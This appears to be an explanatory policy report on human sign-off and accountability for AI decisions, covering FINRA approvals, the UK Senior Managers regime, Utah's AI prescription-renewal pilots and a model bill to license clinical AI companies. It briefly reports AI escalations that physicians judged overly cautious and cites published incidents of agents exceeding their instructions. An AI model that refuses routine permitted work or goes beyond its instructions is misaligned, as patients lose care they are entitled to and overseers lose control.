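The notice contains unusually good data on how well approval by a qualified person works. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so principals should have approved all of the roughly 177,000 required filings that FINRA's staff reviewed from 2023 to 2025. The staff still found that 24 percent of those filed before first use and 10 percent of those filed after it did not fully comply with the rules. Some of the faults were only technical. There is also no comparison group without approval, so we can't tell from the figures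 how many errors principals removed before filing.

New firms did much worse, with 889 of their 1,295 first-year filings (69 percent) noncompliant, although the principals who approved them needed the same registration as principals at other firms. A credential evidently does not make up for a firm's inexperience with the rules. The high rate also supports FINRA's plan to start the year of advance filing with a new firm's first filing, since many firms wait months to file and so shorten the period.

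FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, because the content standards would not change and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them. That is reasonable for a market summary but less reassuring for a promotion, because a customer may buy the product before anyone notices that the message was misleading.

The current rule remains in force. FINRA plans to file the change with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027, according to its October 2026 policy agenda, and the SEC generally has up to 240 days to decide after publishing a filing. FINRA is also drafting guidance on AI following a roundtable in September. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists another amendment to Rule 2210, approved on 15 October, which allows some projections of investment performance but does not change who approves them.

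FINRA has already dropped a smaller approval requirement. A principal at the broker used to have to approve the allocation when an investment adviser placed one large order for many clients and divided up the trades late. FINRA proposed ending the requirement in July, citing the approval's "limited utility" in an automated environment, and the change took effect on 16 November.

### The UK's Senior Managers regime

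British financial regulation shows how accountability can work without a person approving each output. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis showed how hard it was to hold individuals responsible for banks' failures. It now covers most financial firms.

The regime applies to senior roles such as chief executive, head of risk and, in larger firms, head of operations and technology. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or, for the most important roles at banks and insurers, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) must approve each person before they take up the role. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator can see who was in charge of what.

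If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager responsible for that area or restrict their work. The regulator must first show that the manager did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have been expected to take. Parliament originally passed a law requiring managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but removed that requirement in 2016.

The regime therefore has a named person, liability, a record and an approval that works much like a credential, but the manager does not sign off on individual outputs. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff in important roles are fit for the job. These roles include approving trading algorithms for use. One person can thus be accountable for releasing an algorithm that then makes thousands of trades.

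#### The case for and against

In the 10,000-message example, a senior manager would be accountable for the system as a whole, and nobody would have to work out whether two emails were the same communication. That manager can also pay for better tests or switch the system off, which an employee who approves individual messages often cannot do. The regime also does not depend on anyone reading carefully for hours.

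The PRA has applied the regime to a technology failure. In 2018, many TSB customers lost access to their accounts after the bank moved them to a new computer system. In 2023, the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank examined them properly. A manager who accepted an AI vendor's accuracy figures without testing them might be in a similar position.

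But such cases are rare, and the fine was small compared with the £48.65 million TSB had paid. If managers expect regulators to pursue only the firm, the regime gives them little personal reason to be careful. Those who do worry about liability may respond by collecting paperwork to prove they took reasonable steps, whether or not it makes the system safer.

"Reasonable steps" is also vague when applied to AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use. It can also be hard to tell which manager is responsible. A customer chatbot may involve the managers in charge of retail business, technology and compliance, and each could argue that a failure occurred in someone else's area.

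The most serious objection is that the manager's liability does not require anyone to read a particular message before it goes out, and a fine two years later does not return a misled customer's savings. Role-based liability therefore suits balance alerts and routine chatbot replies better than promotions of complex investments, where a single approval can protect thousands of people before they buy.

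## Prescription renewals in Utah, where the requirement was relaxed

Utah has agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions under the name of a physician who has not looked at the case. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the service under a regulatory mitigation agreement, which temporarily and conditionally waives named rules for a company testing an AI service. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates these agreements and can end this one at any time. Physicians review every renewal at first, and the agreement then reduces their review in stages.

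Doctronic argues that renewals are mostly routine and that waiting for them makes people stop taking their medicine. All but five Utah counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that not taking prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, but that figure includes patients who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals would not fix that.

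### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has used up her refills of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed despite its title, sets out these steps:

1. She creates a free account, and an outside service verifies her identity.
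2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers.
3. The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a Utah physician.
4. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new symptoms or other medicines. It also asks about recent illness and any laboratory tests she should have had.
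5. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or escalates the case, which means referring it to a physician.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a human review at any point.

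This division of labour resembles the insurance laws that let software approve care but require a clinician to refuse it. The justification for those laws doesn't apply here, however, because a wrongly approved renewal harms the patient rather than the company. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026), so it has a commercial reason to approve.

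### Which medicines the AI may renew

The agreement's formulary, the list of drugs the AI may renew, has 192 entries. Many are vitamins, allergy tablets and common painkillers. Others are antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs, steroids and blood thinners. The list also included flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) described the formulary as excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the drugs on it. The AI may renew metformin and statins, although the same memorandum explains that kidney tests matter for patients on metformin and liver tests for those on statins. The memorandum also calls for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic that was on the formulary from the start.

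The memorandum proposed stricter rules for the riskier drugs after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. Doctronic would drop flecainide. Before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would ask the patient about bleeding, warning signs of a stroke, interacting medicines and planned surgery, and a "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that one drug (presumably flecainide) is no longer on the formulary and that the process for certain others is clearer.

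### What Utah waived

Under the waivers in Schedule A of the agreement, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses and disciplines health professionals, will not enforce the rules on unlawful conduct, such as practising without a licence, against the AI's renewals. The schedule also relaxes the state's telehealth rules. For example, a telehealth provider must normally take a clinical history, but the AI meets that duty by following Doctronic's own workflow. The AI also doesn't have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient, although the company must log each of the AI's decisions.

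These waivers bind only the licensing division and apply only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. All federal law still applies, as does any state law that the agreement does not expressly waive.

#### The named prescriber

The most unusual waiver protects Doctronic's clinicians rather than its software. The division will not discipline a clinician for being the "named prescriber" on a renewal that the AI authorised. This protection applies only if the clinician's sole part in the renewal is to serve as the named prescriber in reliance on the AI, and the clinician does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider.

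The protection therefore depends on the clinician staying uninvolved. A clinician who phones the patient to ask about dizziness no longer meets the conditions. The same seems true of one who takes a call from a pharmacist, since pharmacists are health care providers too. Doctronic would probably have to send such calls to a different physician. A physician who reviews the case before the renewal goes out also does more than allow their name to be used, so the waiver seems designed mainly for the later phases, when most renewals go out without review.

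Two of the five elements of a sign-off clearly survive. The prescription still carries the name of a natural person, who still holds a credential. The duty to review is gone. Liability is weaker because the state has given up professional discipline, its most direct means of making a prescriber careful. The record misleads readers who don't know about the arrangement, because a prescriber's name normally means that the prescriber made a decision.

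The physician's name on the renewal may still serve two purposes. Pharmacies' and insurers' computer systems generally require a licensed prescriber on every prescription. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the prescription of a practitioner licensed to administer them, and Utah cannot waive that requirement. The name allows Doctronic to argue that it complies, but a court might ask whether a physician who made no decision prescribed anything.

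Federal rules on controlled drugs let a secretary do the paperwork but require the practitioner to decide whether to prescribe. In Utah, software makes the renewal decision and the practitioner's role is a formality. That is less human involvement than at Cigna, where medical directors had to click to deny a claim.

California is moving in the opposite direction with AB 1979, which protects clinicians' independent judgment starting in 2027. That protection helps clinicians who disagree with a model, but a named prescriber in Utah may never learn that the model produced an output they would disagree with.

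### Liability for a harmful renewal

The agreement leaves patients free to sue. But when the pilot began, Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor-patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) drew attention to the disclaimer in March.

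In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and not to apply the cap to renewals under the pilot. It reasoned that the company was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes ordinary physicians to malpractice claims. According to the state's slides, Doctronic's terms have since changed to clarify liability. The office's newer agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company's terms from disclaiming or limiting liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and requires the company to submit those terms for review before launch.

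It is uncertain whether a patient who sued would win. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable for errors by medical AI, mostly because few people have brought such cases. Doctronic has an AI malpractice insurance policy, which it describes as the first of its kind. The policy should help ensure that someone can pay damages, but a company's insurance puts less pressure on an individual than the possible loss of a licence.

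### How the review shrinks

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the fact, so a patient may already have taken the drug when a physician finds a mistake. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

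Some press accounts differ from the signed agreement. Medical Economics describes the first threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, whereas the agreement sets it by number of patients. The formulary has nine drug classes, so 250 in each could mean as many as 2,250 renewals before the AI acts alone. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check 10 percent of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires them to check every case in both of the first two phases. For 1,000 second-phase patients with one renewal each, that would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The office can amend the protocol in writing, so these accounts may reflect later changes.

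The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate of agreement. Utah did set minimums for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, the rate at which physicians agree with Legion's AI must exceed 98 percent over the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and 99 percent over the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Legion's AI may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

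Nolla's AI does something harder. It issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin, choosing only from preapproved options on the basis of photographs and structured clinical data. Yet according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), its period of review before issue is the shortest of the three:

| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Later sampling |
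|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10 percent a month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Daily, during a stage of 500 patients | Sample each week |

The low risk of the products reasonably justifies Nolla's shorter test, since a wrong acne cream may irritate the skin while a wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill.

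As with the broker's chatbot replies, light sampling can miss rare errors. Suppose Doctronic's system reaches phase three, issues 1,000 renewals a month, and gets five of them dangerously wrong. A 5 percent sample has about a 23 percent chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10 percent sample has about a 41 percent chance.

### The first five months

Before the pilot, there was little evidence about how well the system handled renewals. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. The study tested diagnosis and treatment of new complaints rather than renewals. Pavelle and his co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, co-authored the study with others.

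In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The first physician agreed with 91 percent of the renewal recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. Including cases where only the second physician agreed, the figure was 97 percent. Physicians judged 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

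For 100 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows, if the 69 percent applies to all escalations:

| What the AI did | What the physicians concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Escalated | Escalation appropriate | 19 |
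| Escalated | Escalation overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician to review each case agreed with the AI on about 85 of the 100 requests. Most of the disagreements were about excessive caution, which delays a renewal but rarely causes more serious harm. The six contested renewals matter more for safety.

#### Why counting either physician raises the figure

The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. If the second physician had also read the 66 renewals that the first approved, they might have objected to some.

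The effect can be large. If two physicians judge independently and each agrees with the AI with probability a, the chance that at least one of them agrees is:

1 − (1 − a)²

At a = 0.91, this gives 99 percent. A system whose recommendations each physician accepted only half the time would still score 75 percent.

The state reasonably responds that physicians also disagree with one another. The second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the contested renewals, so some of the first physicians' objections probably reflect ordinary differences in judgment. The state goes further in its slides, reporting that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages are not enough to establish this, because the second physician read only contested cases. Measuring how often two physicians agree in general would require both to read the same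 random set of cases without seeing each other's answers.

Neither figure would meet Legion's standard of more than 98 percent, although Doctronic's AI handles a much wider range of drugs and the two pilots may count agreement differently.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't discover it, the file would look the same as a healthy patient's, and two physicians could agree with the AI's mistaken decision. Li and colleagues' proof about checkers who see only the record applies here.

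#### What 250 clean cases would show

Even a perfect first phase would be limited evidence of safety. Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The highest error rate that is still compatible with it at 95 percent confidence solves:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

The upper limit on the error rate is about 1.2 percent. At that rate, about 120 of the next 10,000 renewals would be wrong. After 1,250 cases without an error, the limit falls to about 0.24 percent, or 24 in 10,000. For Nolla's first 100 patients, the limit is about 3 percent.

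The calculation assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, there are fewer than two patients per drug on average, so physicians may see hardly any renewals of the riskiest drugs before the AI acts alone. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Physicians found some escalations overly cautious, and Oskowitz said that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Approving all of those escalations would raise approvals from 72 to 81 in every 100 requests. But the extra approvals would be borderline cases, and the old results would not show how the tuned system handles them.

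The other safety evidence is encouraging but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the contested cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

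### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and look for side effects and interactions, and that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In its proposal, Doctronic had promised to share its results with the board and described the pilot as an opportunity for the board to learn.

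Speaking only for himself, Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the message to members was, in effect, "no, you don't have a say in it". The same article reports that a different board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme.

The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the medical board's role is advisory, and that the state's open meetings law allows such letters to come only out of public meetings. They offered to review the data with the board as it came in.

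The reply addresses the concern about patients in April but not the board's main objection, that the AI should not be allowed to authorise refills at all. While a physician reads and approves each renewal, the AI only prepares it, so the board's argument applies fully only once that review ends.

#### How good ordinary renewals are

The May memorandum contains a better argument for the state. It compares the AI with renewals as they happen now, rather than with a careful physician who has the whole file. In many practices, a covering clinician gives limited attention to each request in a queue. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. If human sign-off on a renewal is often a formality, removing it does less harm than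 the board suggests.

The office concedes two weaknesses in this comparison. There is little national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal, and emergency doctors and pharmacists have information that a text conversation lacks, such as a physical examination or their own memory of the customer. Test results and past notes matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews.

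The office considered requiring either access to the patient's health record or a free video visit for every renewal. It rejected this because an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the rule could exclude the people the pilot is meant to help. It instead recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline them. This keeps the service open to everyone, but the AI and its reviewers have the least information about the patients who decline.

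AI renewals also have a drawback that agreement rates do not measure. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for checks and preventive care, according to Stanford Law School. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may never learn that the AI renewed it, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) points out.

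Other groups supported the board. The consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) backed suspension in May, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for physician oversight. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June record a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards saying that its guidance treats AI as a tool for clinicians and that it had no framework for AI that acts alone. One board member complained that the state had started by asking how to do this rather than whether to. The AI office and the board have formed a joint working group. The state has also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals and some long-term models, one of which would treat an AI system somewhat like a physician in training who earns a licence.

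### Where the pilot stands

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one seven months into the pilot. Either the service had attracted fewer than 250 patients, or the state had kept the full review longer than the signed text requires, perhaps by counting renewals in each drug class. The AI office had also started an independent review of Doctronic's data. In March, critics had said the plan lacked such a review.

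The agreement's 12 months began when the parties signed it in October 2025, more than two months before the service launched, and ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months if it did so at least 30 days before the end. It is unclear whether the state granted one or phase two has begun. Without an extension the waivers lapse, although Doctronic could probably continue offering renewals if a physician reviewed and approved each one, since that is close to ordinary practice. Under Nolla's agreement, the year starts when the service becomes available, so none of it is lost before launch.

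Nolla's pilot runs until 5 October 2027, and Utah has expanded the programme by approving August AI, another company whose software will authorise routine refills. Mello had warned that approving one limited use of AI in health care can quickly lead to much wider use than anyone first envisioned.

Federal law may set a limit that Utah cannot waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission before use. She also asked whether an AI tool can prescribe or refill a drug, or whether only licensed human physicians can. If only physicians can, it may not be enough for a prescriber merely to put their name on a renewal.

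## Why a model cannot supply the sign-off

In Utah, a physician's name stays on a prescription renewal even when software alone has made the decision. The simplest explanation is that existing laws require a human or a licensed individual to sign. There are also practical objections to replacing the physician with a model. Nobody can punish a model or question it later as the decision-maker, and liability may not make the company behind it careful enough. Legislators could overcome some of these obstacles, and several groups have already drafted proposals for doing so.

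### Skill is not the legal barrier

Even a model that never made a mistake could not sign off. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials, and that on more typical emergency cases it was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the physicians.

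The sign-off laws in the earlier cases set no level of accuracy at which the credential is no longer required. The system that scored 83 percent may not sign prescriptions, although a licensed physician who scored 36 percent still may. Under the EU's draft Annex 22, a model that performs as well as the staff it replaces may check batch records, but a Qualified Person still has to certify the batch.

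Simulated cases also leave out much of medical practice. Whoever wrote up the case already knew the diagnosis and recorded the findings that mattered, whereas real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly or skip the blood test. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a system that readily suspects rare diseases will do well on those cases but might order needless tests for ordinary patients. The emergency cases partly answer that concern. A generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist, and reference materials only partly replace that help. The task also ends with a diagnosis, before anyone has to choose a treatment and notice if it isn't working. These are good reasons to run trials with real patients, but even a perfect trial would not make the system a licensed practitioner.

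A skilled machine could in principle hold a professional licence. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, argues that licences exist mainly to ensure competence and that this purpose also applies to AI. It concludes that an AI system should need a licence before it gives professional advice without supervision.

### Who counts as a signer

The EU's eIDAS regulation defines a signatory as a natural person who creates an electronic signature. Organisations use an electronic seal instead, which shows that a document came from them and has not been altered since. A qualified signature, the most secure kind, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, while a qualified seal creates only a presumption about the document's origin and integrity. A manufacturer could let a model apply the company's seal to a thousand laboratory certificates. Customers would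 know that the certificates came from the manufacturer and were unaltered, but not whether anyone had approved the results.

US law is looser. Under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, only a person can adopt an electronic signature, but "person" includes corporations and other legal entities. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without an individual's review at the time. A contract can be valid even if an electronic agent formed it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. A model's orders for steel can therefore bind a company even if no human has seen them.

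Professional sign-offs still require humans mostly because of rules on credentials, such as those for Texas engineers, lawyers who sign court papers and prescribers of controlled drugs. The American Medical Association's policy, as reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), is narrower still. It defines the "qualified human" who intervenes in clinical decisions influenced by AI as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI.

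These definitions settle the question today, but they are a poor argument against changing the law. Legislatures made companies legal persons, and they could define "practitioner" to include software. Anyone who opposes that change needs a reason why a human should have to sign.

### What a penalty can do to a model

Regulators suspend dangerous practitioners to protect the public, and they could similarly order a company to withdraw a faulty version of a model everywhere on the same day. Courts cannot imprison a model, and compensation is harder than withdrawal because a model owns nothing. Any damages must come from its developer, its deployer or an insurer.

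Penalties are valuable largely because they make people careful before anything goes wrong. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* argues that the threat of sanctions may get human professionals to meet the standard but is unlikely to change how an AI system behaves. Disciplining the programmers instead makes less sense the more the system's errors come from machine learning rather than from anything a programmer wrote.

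A current model's output may well change if its instructions mention a penalty. But an invented penalty would presumably work as well as a real one, so the regulator's actual powers would add nothing. Developers can retrain a model on its errors, which may improve later versions. The developer decides whether to do this, so a penalty would have to apply to the developer.

Some penalties also depend on what the signer knew. Prison under Sarbanes-Oxley requires a knowingly false certification, and Judge Castel had to find bad faith before he could sanction the lawyers in *Mata*. To apply such a rule to a model, a court would have to decide what the model knew and intended, and courts have no established test for that.

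### Whether developer liability would do the same work

Liability can still prevent harm if it makes the company behind the model careful. AMA policy already holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. An opinion piece summarised in CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* also proposes duties for organisations that develop and deploy AI, including accuracy testing, recordkeeping and liability for foreseeable harm, instead of licences for algorithms. This makes sense for systematic errors because a developer can correct the fault for every later patient, while a physician who spots a mistake can correct one case.

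Under existing law, an injured patient can bring two main kinds of claim. In a malpractice claim, the court asks whether the care fell below the profession's standard. In a product liability claim over a design, the test is either whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect or whether its risks outweighed its usefulness. According to *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, both product tests can, at least initially, cover the shift from tools to autonomous systems.

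*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) rejects the defence that nobody could have predicted what a developer's model did. It argues that legal foreseeability concerns the kind of harm rather than the exact way it happened, and that published incidents have put companies on notice that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. It cites a suit that California filed on 16 November 2026 as a current test of developers' duties. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

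#### Where company liability falls short

Liability motivates a company to prevent harm only to the extent that injured people claim compensation. Suppose a company's software makes a million renewal decisions a year, and one in 1,000 harms a patient, at an average cost of $20,000. The total harm is $20 million. If only one injured patient in 50 wins compensation, the company pays $400,000. A $2 million repair that prevented all the harm would cost the company more than it saved, even though it would save patients $20 million.

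Injured patients often do not sue human physicians either. But a licensing board can end a physician's career over a single complaint, even when the damages are small. A state could get a similar effect by licensing the company and threatening to revoke the licence.

The signer's power to refuse is harder to replace. An engineer who will not seal a drawing can stop the project, and can tell an impatient employer that sealing it might mean losing their licence. A company's liability gives no particular employee that power or that excuse. But a licence doesn't guarantee that its holder will use that power. Cigna's medical directors were licensed and, if ProPublica's account is right, still signed denials in batches.

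Companies were already liable for false accounts before the Enron scandal, but Congress still required two named executives to certify the figures personally afterward. This is evidence that legislators thought company liability was insufficient, although it doesn't prove that personal certification works better.

### Versions, copies and later questions

An insurer might run 500 copies of one model and replace the model every few months. If one copy wrongly recommends refusing a scan, disciplining that copy alone would be pointless, because the other 499 would probably make the same mistake with the same file. By the time the patient complains, the company may have retired the version that made the recommendation. A physician's knowledge also changes over the years, but the same person can still answer for a decision months after signing it.

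Judge Castel could question LoDuca and Schwartz under oath about what they knew and when. A model asked to explain a decision from three months ago generates a new output based on whatever records it receives. Human witnesses also forget and rationalise, but a court can compare their testimony with their emails, and they risk prosecution if they lie.

Software has one advantage over a physician here. If the company has kept the exact version, an investigator can resubmit the same file with only the patient's age changed and see whether the decision changes. If the model's outputs vary from run to run, the investigator may need many runs, but could then estimate how often the model makes the error. These tests would probably be better evidence of a pattern across thousands of patients than anyone's testimony.

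The advantage depends on preserving the model. A company that builds its service on another firm's language model usually can't keep a copy, and the supplier may change or withdraw the model.

### The Cicero Institute's bill

The boldest proposal is the AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the institute posted version 2.1 on 25 September 2026. Earlier versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa that year did not pass. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which promotes model bills to state legislators, also posted the bill as a draft, titled *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate.

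The full text of version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) dates from August and contains the main provisions that Nonalgorithmic describes in version 2.1. The institute argues that states should supervise medical AI because people will use it whatever legislators do. It also argues that long waits and a shortage of clinicians are already harming patients. It compares AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose professions also developed through supervised practice.

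#### A licence for the company

The bill creates a new kind of health care provider, defined as a "corporate or legal entity", so a company holds the licence, not the model. The bill always requires a licensed operator for fully autonomous AI, but it requires one for AI that only advises mainly when the condition is critical or urgent and people rely on the advice in place of their own judgment.

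Under the bill, a licensed company can let its software diagnose patients, treat them and prescribe non-controlled drugs without a human supervising each case. To allow this, the bill waives state bans on companies practising medicine, which exist largely to keep commercial pressure from influencing physicians' judgment.

New companies normally spend two years on a provisional licence, during which the state can cap the number of patients or require physicians to review the first cases. To get a full licence, a company must show that its software performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

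#### The 90-day default

The state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the company's data collection needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once its designated official swears, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the insurance, safety and reporting requirements.

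The automatic licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first, so the state can still refuse late. But the software might treat its first patient before an understaffed agency has read the safety data. Even this bill relies on a human sign-off at that point, because the designated official must be a natural person.

#### The shielded medical director

Under the bill, a company whose software takes clinical actions must appoint a licensed physician as medical director to oversee its safety protocols, its rules for referring patients to humans, and its quality checks. The appointment alone does not count as practising medicine on the software's patients and creates no "per-se professional liability" for its outputs. A patient could perhaps still sue a director who approved a reckless protocol, but holding the post does not in itself make a physician professionally answerable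 for a particular decision. Utah's waiver at least keeps a prescriber's name on each prescription renewal.

The institute's memo for legislators, also titled *The AI Clinical Services Act*, promises that states would license, insure and regulate an AI that acts like a doctor the same way they do doctors. Nonalgorithmic objects that a physician's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice, while the AI's licence would bind a company.

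#### Money and rulemaking

The bill requires applicants to carry malpractice insurance in line with that of human specialists, adjusted for the number of patients. Its example is $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total, plus a bond of at least $50,000. A faulty update could injure 1,000 patients before anyone notices, which one physician is unlikely to do. If damages were $20,000 per patient, the total would be $20 million. The example policy and the minimum bond would cover about 15 percent of that, and the rest would depend on the company's own assets.

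The bill also caps damages for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering, while a company is in the trial period and substantially complies with the law. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct.

Six of the nine members of an advisory board must approve any later state rule that materially restricts these companies. The governor appoints all nine and can remove them at will. Four are licensed clinicians, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as AI and health administration. Any four members can therefore block a safety rule. The state must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. The institute presents these provisions as a safeguard against clinicians protecting their own trade. Nonalgorithmic points out that the cap and the voting rule serve AI companies' economic interests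 just as plainly.

The bill addresses the problem of vanished versions by requiring companies to keep an unalterable copy of each version they use, so that the state can replay a decision. But the requirement does not cover parts the company can't access, and the bill gives general-purpose language models as an example. A company that rents its model would have to preserve its own instructions but not the model itself. Companies also have to keep the copies for only two years. The bill requires insurance to continue for the state's malpractice time limit plus a year, so the copies could be gone while the insurance is still in force.

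### The AMA's alternative

The AMA answered with two documents in October 2026. The first is a governance framework for AI that takes on clinical functions. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, describes the framework's four questions, which cover which tasks an AI system may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. The framework uses the word "licensure", but in a footnote that Nonalgorithmic quotes, the AMA defines this as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not a licence to practise medicine.

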